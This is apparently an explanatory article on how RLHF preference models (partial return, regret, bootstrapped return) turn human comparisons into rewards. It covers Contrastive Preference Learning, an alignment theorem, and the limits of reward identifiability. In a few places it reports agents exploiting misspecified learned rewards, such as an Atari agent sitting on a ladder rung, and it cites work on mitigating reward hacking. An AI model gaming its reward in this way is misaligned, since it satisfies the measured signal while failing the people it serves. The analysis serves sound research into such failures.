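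The researchers tested this in 1,080 learning runs on 90 small grids. In each run, they compared an agent that added up the fitted scores with one that always took the action with the highest immediate score. The agents performed differently in 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal.

One way to remove the problem is to subtract the highest score in each state from all the scores there, which makes the maximum exactly 0. After this correction, the two agents behaved identically on the 90 grids. But Knox and colleagues advise against it, because it can do harm if the judges were in fact scoring outcomes. In that case, the fitted scores for the machine are −1 for servicing, 0 for skipping and −10 for breaking. At step 20 a neglected machine can only break, so the highest score in that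 state is −10, which the correction raises to 0. The agent then gains nothing by servicing the machine.

They prefer to extend clips past the end of an episode with steps whose reward is always 0. On their grids, this moved the maximum scores closer to 0, but not all the way.

The same argument suggests another way to interpret language model training. Standard training treats each response as the end of an episode. In a long conversation, this is hard to justify if the reward model's output is a reward, but correct if it is an advantage, because an advantage already includes what happens later. The software is the same under both interpretations. But the chatbot that advises an owner to leave the machine alone is scored correctly only if the judge foresaw the breakdown.

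### Learning a policy directly from the choices

If the highest advantage identifies the best action, engineers can do without reinforcement learning, most simply by fitting g and always taking the action with the highest score. But *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) points out that this fit doesn't force the best action in every state to have an advantage of 0, so the fitted numbers may not be the advantages of any possible reward function.

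Their own method starts from an agent that earns a bonus for keeping its choices random, on top of the ordinary reward. A constant α sets the size of the bonus. For such an agent, the best policy π* and the advantages contain the same information:

$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The probabilities of the actions in a state have to add up to 1, which automatically keeps the advantages consistent. Putting this expression into the regret model gives

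$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \text{logistic}\left( \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a^1_t \mid s^1_t) - \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a^2_t \mid s^2_t) \right)$$

Training adjusts the policy π to make the observed choices as probable as possible. It needs no reward model and no further experience in the environment. Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons from judges who choose by regret, this training finds the best policy for this kind of agent.

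In the machine example, the agent has a choice only at step 0. Everything afterwards happens with probability 1, whose logarithm is 0, so with α = 1 the probability that a judge prefers servicing equals the probability that the policy services the machine. If 40 of 100 judges prefer the servicing clip, the trained policy will service the machine 40% of the time. Clips of the breakdown can't correct a mistake in the judges' preferences, because the agent has no choice in those clips and they always score 0, however much the judges dislike them.

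Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with a simulated robot arm, using clips of 64 steps. A computer labelled the clips using advantages calculated from a policy that already succeeded every time. When the policy received exact positions and each clip appeared in only one comparison, the method beat a standard approach, which learns a reward first and then a policy, on five of the six tasks. With camera images, the two methods did about equally well on most tasks unless the researchers labelled many more pairs. The new method trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5 and used less than a quarter of the parameters.

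The labels in these experiments were designed to follow regret, so the results show how well the method works if its assumption holds. Hejna and colleagues also tested it on four sets of human choices about simulated walking and hopping robots, which Kim and colleagues had collected for the Preference Transformer. Contrastive Preference Learning scored well above the transformer on one set (109 to 87), about the same on another, and below it on the other two, once by a lot (48 to 77). Hejna and colleagues suspect the labels in that last set don't follow regret, because one person produced them using rules planned in advance.

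With few comparisons, many policies fit the labels equally well, including some that favour actions the judges never saw, so Hejna and colleagues add a term that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. They also have to assume they know how steeply the judge discounts the future. *Direct Preference Optimization*, a widely used way of training language models on choices without a separate reward model, is the special case of their method in which each clip is one response and both responses answer the same prompt. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a version of the method that measures each action's probability relative to its probability under a reference policy.

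### Persuading judges to follow the formula

Engineers can ask people to use the formula that their software assumes, instead of looking for the formula that people already use. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways to do this with the delivery task. They displayed each clip's partial return or regret on the screen, trained people to calculate one of the two, or changed only the question. The question for partial return was "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the question for regret was "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Control groups had learned the same rewards but got none of this help. In a follow-up, judges who had trained on the delivery task compared clips from a space game with different rewards.

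The table gives the share of choices that matched a perfectly consistent follower of each model:

| Help given to judges | Partial return: control group | Partial return: with help | Regret: control group | Regret: with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the screen | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same task | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new task | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
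| Reworded question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

The first experiment had about 40 people in each group and the others only nine or ten, so small differences in the lower rows mean little. The larger differences show that people without help were closer to regret than to partial return in every experiment, but were easier to move towards partial return, which they can work out from the clip alone. Training in regret improved agreement on the same task but didn't carry over to the space game. There, judges trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and less confidence in their calculations than those trained in partial return, but agreed more with their rule, giving it 6.6 out of 7 against 4.8 for partial return. They apparently thought regret was the right standard but found it hard to apply.

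Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried rewording the question on a map with tunnels that send the van to a random place. A question meant to make judges use regret lowered their agreement with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%. Another, meant to make them count luck as well as decisions, raised agreement with that standard from 67.8% to 69.4%. Neither change was statistically significant.

Better agreement usually produced better reward functions, with one clear exception. After training on the delivery task, judges' choices matched partial return much more closely, but the reward functions learned from those choices were poor. The clips came from random moves and left out the pairs needed to learn, under partial return, whether finishing is better than carrying on. Adding 50 artificial comparisons of that kind helped considerably.

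### When judges cannot see the consequence coming

The regret model assumes that judges recognise the best action when they see it. In these experiments, the distant future was fairly easy to predict, because the maps were fully visible, the judges knew the rewards, and even the tunnels followed a rule they had learned. Yet on the maps without tunnels, 27% to 44% of choices by people without help went against what regret prescribed. About a quarter still did when the exact regret was on the screen. Some of these people may have disagreed with the standard or answered carelessly, so this isn't a direct measure of foresight. But there is little reason to expect better from judges who must predict an unfamiliar machine's condition twenty steps ahead. The customers in the study by Liang and colleagues were in a similar position, because they rated shopping advice before they knew how the purchase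 would turn out.

In the machine example, a judge needs only a little foresight to favor servicing. Suppose a judge believes that a neglected machine breaks with probability p. They expect skipping to cost 10p and servicing to cost 1, so they prefer servicing with probability logistic(10p − 1). Any p above 0.1 makes servicing the more likely choice, and at p = 0.3 they choose it 88% of the time. A judge who doesn't know that neglect leads to breakdowns has p = 0 and prefers skipping with probability 0.73. This equals the partial-return figure, even though the judge is sincerely trying to pick the better decision.

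In a mixed group, the result depends on what share of the judges know about machines. If mechanics nearly always choose servicing and everyone else chooses skipping 73% of the time, just under a third of the judges must be mechanics before most labels favour servicing. If the others choose skipping more often, the share has to be closer to half. Collecting more labels from the same group won't help, because it only measures the same split more precisely.

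Asking such judges to focus on decisions can make things worse. Suppose none of them knows why machines break. If they score outcomes, they will still mark down the clip in which the machine breaks, and a reinforcement learning algorithm can trace that loss back to step 0 by itself. If they score decisions, they will find nothing wrong with the agent's behaviour at step 18 and will rate the clip equal to an uneventful one. They will also see nothing wrong with skipping the service at step 0. None of their labels will then reflect the loss of 10, so the agent will learn to skip servicing to save its cost.

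## Separating what judges want from what they expect

A judge who has no idea why machines break still knows that a breakdown is bad. The regret model cannot use that knowledge, because it reads every choice as a verdict on the agent's decisions from someone who understands the environment. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice between Partial Trajectories*, propose a preference model that separates what the judge wants from what the judge expects. A clip's score is its partial return plus the judge's own estimate, right or wrong, of the rewards that will follow its last state:

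$$B(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_n)$$

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \text{logistic}\left( B(\sigma^1) - B(\sigma^2) \right)$$

This score is called the bootstrapped return. In reinforcement learning, bootstrapping means building one estimate partly from another, as temporal-difference learning does. The reward r represents the judge's goals, and V represents the judge's forecasts. Engineers fit both to the judge's choices, then train the agent on the fitted r and discard the fitted V.

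### A false belief about a treasure

Marklund and Van Roy use the example of a grid containing a treasure. Clip A shows the agent taking one step to the left edge, and clip B shows it taking two steps along the other route. Each step earns a reward of −1, so the partial returns are −1 for A and −2 for B. A judge who thinks an agent leaving on the left reappears on the right will prefer A, while a judge who thinks the left edge is a dead end will prefer B.

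To put numbers on this, suppose the agent starts in the second cell of a seven-cell corridor, with a treasure worth 10 in the seventh. Clip A ends in cell 1 and clip B in cell 4. The bootstrapped returns are:

| Judge's belief | Clip A | Clip B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corridor wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 | 0.95 |
| The left edge is a wall | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 | 0.12 |

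Partial return would give 0.73 for both judges, since it ignores their beliefs.

Now suppose the left edge really is a wall, the judge believes otherwise, and the agent has a correct model of the environment. Under the regret model, the judge's choices mean that walking left is the best action in cell 1. Walking left there only leaves the agent where it was, so the agent can fit the choices only by inferring a large reward for bumping into the wall. The judge's false belief thus leads the agent to learn the wrong goal, and it bumps into the wall over and over.

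Under the bootstrapped-return model, the same judge's choices fit a reward of −1 per step, a reward of 10 for the treasure, and a forecast of 9 for cell 1. The forecast is wrong, but the agent never uses it. The agent combines the rewards with its own knowledge of the wall and walks right.

### Two judges of the same machine

The judge who thinks a neglected machine breaks with probability p prefers servicing with probability logistic(10p − 1), which is 98% when p = 0.5. This judge is choosing by bootstrapped return and forecasts 0 after servicing and −10p after skipping.

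This one pair cannot separate goals from forecasts. At p = 0.5 the servicing clip leads by 4, which could mean that the judge gives servicing a reward of −1 and thinks it averts an expected loss of 5, or that the judge enjoys watching maintenance and gives it a reward of 4. Other pairs can distinguish these explanations. The table shows the gap in scores between the better-known alternatives for two judges, one who has never heard of breakdowns and one who thinks they happen half the time. An engineer can calculate each gap from the choice frequencies, because the gap equals the log of the odds.

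| Pair | Gap at p = 0 | Gap at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–4: servicing minus skipping | −1 | 4 |
| Steps 1–4: serviced machine minus neglected one | 0 | 5 |
| Step 4 alone: serviced machine minus neglected one | 0 | 5 |
| Steps 18–22: uneventful clip minus breakdown | 10 | 10 |

The first two rows differ only in whether the clips include step 0, so the difference between them is the reward for servicing relative to skipping, which is −1 for both judges. The second and third rows show that the gap of 5 is a forecast, which counts once regardless of the clip's length. If the second judge disliked the sight of a neglected machine, the gap would grow with the number of steps shown, from 1.25 for one step to 5 for four.

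Both judges' comparisons therefore yield the same rewards, −1 for servicing and −10 for breaking, although the judges disagree about the opening pair. An agent that has learned from experience that neglected machines break will service the machine, even if it learned its rewards entirely from the judge who prefers skipping.

However, the conditions for partial return apply here too. Some clips must show a breakdown, and the agent must look at least twenty steps ahead. If no clip shows a breakdown, the fitted V will include a mechanic's foresight about breakdowns, and an agent trained on r alone will skip the service.

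### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works for a broad class of judges. Their theorem distinguishes preferences over clips, written ⪰_c, from preferences over whole futures, written ⪰. A future is an endless sequence of states and actions, and a lottery ℓ is a probability distribution over futures.

The first axiom is that some reward function r expresses the judge's preferences over lotteries. Writing $v_\gamma(\ell)$ for the expected discounted return of ℓ under r,

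$$\ell \succeq \ell' \iff \lim_{\gamma \to 1} \left[ v_\gamma(\ell) - v_\gamma(\ell') \right] \ge 0$$

The second axiom connects clips to futures. The judge has in mind some policy π and some account P of how the environment responds to actions. Let $F(\sigma)$ be the lottery that starts with clip σ and continues from its last state according to π and P. Then

$$\sigma^1 \succeq_c \sigma^2 \iff F(\sigma^1) \succeq F(\sigma^2)$$

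Under the axiom, the judge prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following from it. The axiom also requires that, in these imagined futures, the long-run share of time spent in each state is the same wherever the future starts.

The theorem has two parts. First, some pair (r, V) reproduces every choice between clips, meaning that the judge weakly prefers the clip with the higher bootstrapped return. Second, in every such pair, r represents the judge's preferences over whole futures. The second part holds even if P is false and π is a poor policy.

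The proof of the first part subtracts the long-run average reward from the reward at each step so that the infinite sum converges. By the second axiom, the average is the same for every clip, so subtracting it doesn't change any comparison. The remaining sum consists of the rewards inside the clip and a finite value for its last state.

The second part depends on showing that any two reward functions that reproduce the choices can differ only by a scale factor and an added constant. The proof uses clips that end in the same state, so that V cancels. Comparisons of one-step clips give the order of the rewards. To find the spacing between them, the proof compares many repetitions of one step with a long mixture of the best and worst steps. In the machine example, a judge would be indifferent between a clip of 100 services and a clip of 10 breakdowns and 90 quiet steps, so a service's reward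 lies a tenth of the way from that of a quiet step to that of a breakdown.

No real machine produces either clip. The theorem assumes that judges can compare sequences of any length, including impossible ones. Short clips can be enough if choices follow the logistic formula, because the choice frequencies then show the size of each gap as well as its direction.

The judge's forecast may be wrong, but it has to be the same for all clips that end in the same state. Someone who watches a neglected machine run smoothly and becomes less worried about breakdowns breaks this rule, since their forecast depends on the whole clip. Marklund and Van Roy suggest extending the model to judges who update their beliefs as they watch. *SP3O* (2026), a method that learns from comparisons without a reward model, similarly assumes that judges learn from the clips how the current policy behaves and extrapolate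 from there. Such a judge may expect a careless agent to stay careless, so their forecasts can differ for two clips that end in the same state.

The judge's idea of the state may also differ from the model's. Van Roy (2025) points out in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* that people may represent a situation in their own way and attach rewards to that representation. If the judge remembers whether anyone serviced the machine but the model's input doesn't record it, no V over the recorded states can represent the judge's forecast.

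### Permanent harm

The second axiom requires every clip to have only a temporary effect. Delayed outcomes can still satisfy it. For example, if a new machine arrives after step 100 and the cycle starts again, the breakdown at step 20 reduces reward by 10 but does not affect the distant future.

Suppose instead that the harm is irreversible, so the machine stays broken forever and loses 1 at every step from step 20. The futures after servicing and after skipping now have different long-run averages, 0 and −1, and the gap between their total rewards grows without limit, so no finite V can represent it. Under the first axiom, a judge who foresees this would accept any one-off loss to prevent it, even if the chance of a permanent breakdown were one in a million. The theorem doesn't cover such a judge. Deaths, extinctions and lost habitats have the same structure if the judge counts the loss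 forever.

The forecast is finite again if the horizon is finite. Over 100 steps, the permanent breakdown lowers the total reward by 80, and V can be −80. Marklund and Van Roy also extend the theorem to a judge who scores clips by partial return alone. Such a judge has V = 0 everywhere, which breaks the second axiom unless every reward is 0 too. They fix this by adding a fictitious state with reward 0, to which every imagined future leads, without changing any real clip. The same method would cover any finite forecast if the step into the fictitious state gave a reward of V(s). So the theorem can cover judges who assign a finite negative value to permanent harm, but not those who regard it as worse than any finite loss.

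A high price on breakdowns causes trouble even when it is finite. With a forecast of −80, a judge who is sure of the breakdown prefers servicing by a gap of 79 if a service costs 1 and by 70 if it costs 10. The judge will choose servicing every time in both cases, so the labels give almost no information about what servicing costs.

### Forecasts that cancel

A simulation shows the same effect on a smaller scale. Marklund and Van Roy created two artificial judges for a robot on a 5 by 5 grid. Both want the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there. Each step in that corner earns 1, and steps elsewhere earn 0. The first judge knows that the walls are solid. The second believes the robot can pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so it considers every corner close to the goal. Each judge compared clips of length 3, in which the robot moved at random, and chose between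 them by bootstrapped return.

The fitted rewards converged on the same function for both judges. It took roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons per robotics task, but they measured the robot's performance, not the reward's accuracy. The 15,000 figure also comes from an unusually hard case, because Marklund and Van Roy removed all pairs of clips that ended in the same cell. Their judges followed the preference model exactly, so the experiment tests the fitting method but not whether people choose this way.

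Multiplying the first judge's forecasts by 2, 4 and 8 slowed learning considerably, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap between forecasts grows. If the forecasts are equal, a difference of 1 in reward moves the choice probability from 0.5 to 0.73, which a few dozen comparisons can detect. If one clip's forecast already puts it ahead by 8, the same difference moves the probability only from 0.9997 to 0.9999. With that lead, a comparison gives about 1/750 as much information about the reward as it does when the forecasts are equal.

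Comparing clips that end in the same state solves this problem, because V(s_n) then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, whatever the judge believes. In the simulation, this sped up learning, most of all when the forecasts were large.

For the machine, the method works well for the breakdown penalty and badly for the servicing penalty. If a repaired machine is as good as a serviced one, a clip of the breakdown and a clip of a serviced machine at the same steps end in the same state, so the judge's choice reveals only the penalty for breaking down. The two opening clips cannot end in the same state, because servicing is meant to change the machine's condition. To find the servicing penalty, engineers would have to use different clips, perhaps showing the agent servicing a machine that someone has just serviced, or let both clips run past step 20, until the consequences are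 over.

Judges who compare whole episodes have nothing to forecast, because nothing follows the end of an episode. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses whole episodes partly for this reason. Its simulated judges choose by total reward, and with short clips a poor result might have come from a wrong preference model rather than from the repair method being tested.

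Pooling labels from judges with different beliefs lets their forecasts affect the reward estimate again. Suppose half the judges think neglected machines never break and half are certain that they do. Together they prefer servicing in the opening pair 63% of the time, a gap of 0.55, and prefer the serviced machine over steps 1–4 75% of the time, a gap of 1.10. Subtracting gives −0.55 for servicing, although every judge would put it at −1. The error arises because the averaged choices don't follow a logistic curve with a single forecast. Giving each judge a separate V and all of them a shared r would avoid it, but each judge would then have to label enough pairs to estimate their own forecasts.

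### Fitting the wrong model

The three preference models ask different things of the judge:

| Score | What it assumes about the judge | What goes wrong if that is false |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Ignores everything after the clip | Forecasts enter the reward, and the agent pursues means as if they were ends |
| Regret | Understands the environment and recognises the best action | False beliefs turn into false goals |
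| Bootstrapped return | Adds a forecast, accurate or not, that depends only on the last state | Whatever else affects the choice can distort the reward |

Bootstrapped return assumes the least about judges, but it may not describe their choices best. Knox and colleagues fitted a version of it, with correct forecasts, to the choices from their delivery study, and regret matched or beat it at every amount of data. The judges in that study knew the map, so they had few false beliefs to separate out. They also gave some weight to where a clip started, which bootstrapped return leaves out. Marklund and Van Roy note that adding a term for the starting state would make their model general enough to include this.

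They also work out what happens when judges choose by one score and engineers fit another. The table shows whether the learned reward matches the judges' goals, given unlimited comparisons and an agent that knows how the environment really works:

| Judges choose by | Fit partial return | Fit regret | Fit bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret, with true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
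| Regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Partial return is bootstrapped return with every forecast set to 0, so the more general model can learn from partial-return judges without harm. The regret model fails with the same judges because it requires some action in every state to have an advantage of 0. Marklund and Van Roy give an example with a good state and a bad one. Staying in the good state gives a tiny negative reward, leaving it gives 0, and every step in the bad state gives −1. Judges who look at single steps prefer leaving. Under the regret model, this preference means that leaving is the better decision, so the agent moves to the bad state.

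If judges choose by regret and their beliefs are true, all three models learn advantages. The agent can use these as rewards, though Knox and colleagues found that errors accumulate. If the judges' beliefs are false, even bootstrapped return fails. With the wall-bumping agent, for example, a judge who scores decisions puts the false belief into the score of the step itself, so the model cannot assign it to V.

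The bottom row matters most for current practice, since most engineers fit partial return. Suppose action a earns 0 and action b earns 0.5, but the clip of a happens to end in a state the judge values at 1 and the clip of b in a state valued at −1. The scores are 1 and −0.5, so the judge tends to choose the clip with a. If such pairs are common enough in the data, the fitted model assigns the higher reward to a, even when the judge's forecasts are perfectly accurate.

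Simulations give some idea of how much these mismatches matter with limited data. Knox and colleagues generated choices by partial return and by regret in 100 random grid worlds, then fitted both models to each set of choices. Each model did best on the choices it had generated. Fitting the partial return model to regret-based choices did less damage than the reverse.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a severe case of the failure in the table's bottom-left cell. Judges compare single moves from the same starting state. The moves differ only in where they lead, so a partial-return model must explain the judges' forecasts as rewards. With unlimited data, the model learns the value function plus a constant.

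Their example has three states. In a waiting state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave succeeds with a small probability, say 1 in 100 per step. It then reaches a stepping stone with reward −1, from which it can move on to a goal with a large reward, say 20, and afterwards return to waiting. An agent that always moves on earns about 0.19 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, moving on earns about 0.21 per step and staying on the stepping stone earns 1, so the agent stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 per step, the worst possible result.

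Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure wherever a rewarding state is hard to revisit and a useful but unrewarding one is easy to revisit, although they prove it only for this example. They see it in a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent trained on a learned reward played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there.

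The machine example avoids this problem only because the agent can service the machine just once. The judge with p = 0.5 prefers the servicing clip by 4, and a partial-return model may well attribute all of that to the act of servicing. If the agent could repeat the service at every step, its return over the episode would be 400 under the model. Its true return would be −100, ten times worse than letting the machine break. Comparisons that show a second service would correct the model, because the judge sees no further benefit in it and prefers the clip without the added cost.

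## What comparisons cannot identify, however many there are

More comparisons can correct the agent's mistake of servicing its machine at every step. Other mistakes remain after any number of comparisons, because two reward functions can predict exactly the same choices and still make different actions optimal.

Knox and colleagues defined the problem precisely in 2022. Suppose judges follow a known preference model and compare every possible pair of clips of some fixed length, infinitely many times. The preference model is identifiable if, for every environment, clip length and true reward, every reward function that fits those choices perfectly has the same best policies as the true one. The reward itself may remain unknown. If the fitted reward function gives a breakdown a penalty of 12 instead of 10, servicing is still the best policy, so the error doesn't count. When several rewards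 fit the feedback equally well, *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) and other papers call the reward partially identifiable.

### Changes to the reward that change no choice

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward function leave each kind of data exactly as it was. One such change is potential shaping, which gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and turns the reward r into

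$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over consecutive steps, the potentials in the middle cancel, leaving only those of the first and last states. If a neglected machine has a potential of −10 until it breaks, and every other state has a potential of 0, the loss of 10 moves from the breakdown to the decision to neglect it, as it does in RUDDER. Episode totals stay the same, so judges who compare whole episodes make the same choices.

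The table gives the main results for judges who choose by summed reward. "Logistic" judges make mistakes at the rates given by the Bradley–Terry formula, and "noiseless" judges always choose the clip with the higher sum.

| What judges compare | What remains unknown | Enough to find the best policy? |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of any length, logistic | Rewards of steps that cannot happen | Yes |
| Whole episodes, logistic | Potential shaping; rewards of steps the agent can never reach | Yes |
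| Clips of any length, noiseless | The scale, and in some environments much more | Not always |
| Whole episodes, noiseless | Potential shaping, the scale, unreachable steps, and possibly more | Not always |
| Lotteries over whole episodes, noiseless | Potential shaping, the scale, unreachable steps | Yes |

Judges who make mistakes reveal more than judges who never do, because the frequency of their mistakes shows how large the gap between two clips is. A noiseless choice shows only which clip is better. Knox and colleagues give an example in which a safe action earns 0 and a risky one either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal probability. Noiseless judges rank the win above the safe result and the safe result above the loss whether the prize is 11 or 9, even though the risky action is better by 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and worse by 0.5 if it is 9. Logistic judges would prefer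 the safe result to the win 17 times in a million if the prize is 11, and 123 times in a million if it is 9.

Lotteries solve the problem even when the judge makes no mistakes. A judge who compares the safe result with a stated 50-50 lottery between the prize and the loss has to weigh one against the other.

All these results assume that the agent will work in the environment where the judges made their comparisons. Suppose engineers learn a reward from whole episodes of the original machine and then install one that never breaks. Under the true reward, the agent should stop servicing. The reshaped reward still subtracts 10 for skipping, so the agent keeps servicing and loses 1 each time with no benefit. Skalse and colleagues prove a stronger result for any data that depends on the reward only through the values of actions, including choices based on regret. Wherever the new environment responds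 differently to an action, such data do not constrain that action's average reward, provided that rewards can depend on the next state.

### What choices by regret identify

Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model is identifiable. Clips that contain only best actions have zero regret, and all others have positive regret. The zero-regret clips therefore tie for first when the choices are used to rank clips, and any action in one of them is a best action in its state. The proof needs only the order of the clips, so it also works for noiseless judges. It works when the discount factor is unknown too, because the advantages already include the discounting.

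Comparisons don't reveal the separate costs of servicing and a breakdown, even when the judges understand the environment as well as the theorem assumes. The judges make the same choices whether the two costs are 1 and 10 or 3 and 12, because skipping the service has an advantage of −9 in both cases.

### Three ways partial return falls short

**Episodes of different lengths.** If both clips have five steps, adding a constant k to every reward adds 5k to both sums and doesn't affect the choice between them. In a task that always lasts 100 steps, it doesn't change the best policy either. But if the breakdown ends the episode, a serviced machine runs for 100 steps and a neglected one for 21. With k = −0.12, servicing returns −13 and skipping it returns −12.52, so the agent lets the machine break to avoid the negative reward on the remaining steps. Knox and colleagues saw this problem in their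 own experiments and suggest it may partly explain why researchers so often give tasks a fixed length.

Extending clips past the end of an episode determines the constant k. A five-step clip that runs two steps past the end, for example, contains k three times instead of five. Knox and colleagues also recommend this extension for fitted advantages. The guarantee in the first row of the table is so strong for the same reason. Skalse and colleagues allow comparisons between clips of different lengths, including empty ones, and comparing one quiet step with an empty clip shows whether the quiet step scores 0. They leave open what happens when clips must have a minimum or maximum length.

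Comparisons of one-step clips do not depend on the discount factor γ, so the same choices fit both γ = 0.99, at which servicing is better, and γ = 0.85, at which skipping is better. With five-step clips, the choice frequencies contain some information about γ, because a judge who discounts at 0.85 from the first frame counts a breakdown in the last frame as a loss of only 5.2.

**Clips one step too short.** Knox and colleagues also describe a family of tasks that defeats noiseless partial-return judges at any fixed clip length. An agent at a junction can leave immediately for a fee F or take a detour. If clips have n steps, the detour has n + 1, each costing y. The detour is the better route when

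$$(n+1)\,y < F$$

A clip can show at most n steps of the detour. When ny < F, judges prefer every clip without the fee to every clip with it. If both clips include the fee or both omit it, they prefer the one with fewer detour steps. They therefore make the same choices for every y between 0 and F/n, although the better route changes at y = F/(n + 1).

With five-step clips and a fee of 10, a six-step detour is better than paying the fee if each step costs 1.5, for a total of 9, but worse if each step costs 1.8, for a total of 10.8. Five steps cost 7.5 or 9, both less than the fee, so no comparison distinguishes the two step costs. Six-step clips would settle this task, but a seven-step detour would then cause the same problem. A neglected machine could have this structure if it wasted a little material at every step instead of breaking once.

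Logistic judges would answer differently in the two versions, preferring five detour steps to the fee 92% of the time at 1.5 per step and 73% of the time at 1.8.

### Belief times cost

The delay itself limits what comparisons can identify. Let D be the loss from a breakdown and p the judge's estimate of its probability. A judge who adds a forecast to the opening pair of clips prefers servicing with probability logistic(pD − 1). If every clip ends before step 20, the choices depend on D only through the product pD, so comparisons cannot separate D from p. For example, a judge who expects a loss of 10 with probability 0.5 prefers servicing with the same probability as one who is certain of a loss of 5.

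The difference matters if the agent knows the machines better than the judge does. Suppose maintenance records show that 15% of neglected machines break. Skipping then costs 1.5 on average if D is 10, so servicing is right. If D is 5, skipping costs 0.75 and servicing is wrong. The agent has the correct probability but doesn't know the cost to multiply it by. If it uses the judge's product of 5 instead, it services the machine in both cases, and it also services machines that hardly ever break.

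The Alignment Theorem avoids this problem by assuming comparisons of all possible clips, including those that show the breakdown. Without such clips, engineers need independent information about the judge's beliefs. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes a related result by Armstrong and Mindermann about learning both a person's values and how they make decisions from their behaviour. If an algorithm looks for the simplest joint explanation, there are always degenerate solutions that fit the behaviour but get the values wrong.

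Engineers could also tell the judge the probability q of a breakdown. A judge who accepts that number should be indifferent between servicing and skipping when qD = 1, which is at q = 10% if a breakdown costs D = 10 and at q = 20% if D = 5. This is a comparison of lotteries, so it works even with noiseless judges, but it requires them to take stated probabilities at face value.

### Costs too large to measure

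If judges see the breakdown, they don't have to forecast it, but they so rarely prefer the clip containing it that large breakdown costs are hard to tell apart. Logistic judges prefer the breakdown clip to a quiet one about 6.7 times per 1,000 comparisons if a breakdown costs 5, and about 0.05 times per 1,000 if it costs 10. Even at a cost of 5, a hundred comparisons have about an even chance of containing no such choice. At a breakdown probability of 15%, the choice between servicing and skipping depends on which of the two costs is correct.

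Careless mistakes make the matter hard to settle in practice, although unlimited comparisons would settle it in theory. If judges answer at random 10% of the time, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, they prefer the breakdown clip 56 times per 1,000 at a cost of 5 and 50 times at a cost of 10. Telling these rates apart with reasonable confidence would take around 5,000 comparisons. Even then, an error in the assumed rate of random answers could hide the difference. Raising that rate from 10% to 11% makes judges prefer the breakdown clip 5 more times per 1,000, nearly the same increase as lowering the cost from 10 to 5.

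Even with unlimited data, the inferred rewards depend on the assumed shape of the judges' noise. Suppose a service has a reward of −1, a breakdown has a reward of −10, and the judges' noise is logistic. If we assumed normal noise instead, the exact frequencies of their choices would imply that a breakdown is only about 6.4 times as bad as a service. When the probability of a breakdown is 15%, servicing is worthwhile only if a breakdown is more than 6.7 times as bad. The same choices therefore support servicing if we assume logistic noise, but skipping it if we assume normal noise.

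Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) analyse the problem for language models in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*. The error in an estimated reward is roughly the error in the estimated choice probability divided by the slope of the logistic curve. An error of 0.001 in the probability becomes an error of about 0.15 in the reward when the two responses' rewards differ by 5, and about 22 when they differ by 10. The researchers compare new responses with those of a recently trained model, which they update at intervals, instead of those of a weak, fixed model. This keeps the differences small, and the number of comparisons needed grows polynomially with the range of rewards instead of exponentially.

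That method looks for the best response, so it doesn't need to measure how bad a terrible one is. The machine's owner does need that measurement, and comparisons with intermediate events could provide it. If a stall lowers the reward by 3 and a jam lowers it by 6, judges can compare a quiet clip with the stall, the stall with the jam, and the jam with the breakdown. Each gap is then 3 or 4, so judges make between 18 and 47 contrary choices per 1,000, and the gaps add up to the full reduction in reward from the breakdown.

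Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm using only better-or-worse labels can always pick the language model its developer would prefer. Nearly everyone prefers a text without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone prefers safe medical advice to dangerous advice, so the labels make both improvements look equally important. Whitfill and Slocum would ask judges for numbers instead. Their theorem treats each label as a plain ranking. Repeated choices with logistic noise would contain more information, but real datasets usually have only one comparison per pair.

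Five annotators stated how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. This took about 6–10% longer than choosing between the responses. The amounts bunched more tightly around the middle and had thinner tails than a logistic distribution. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. That test favours the first model, since it was trained on answers to the same kind of question. The amounts were also hypothetical, since no annotator paid anything.

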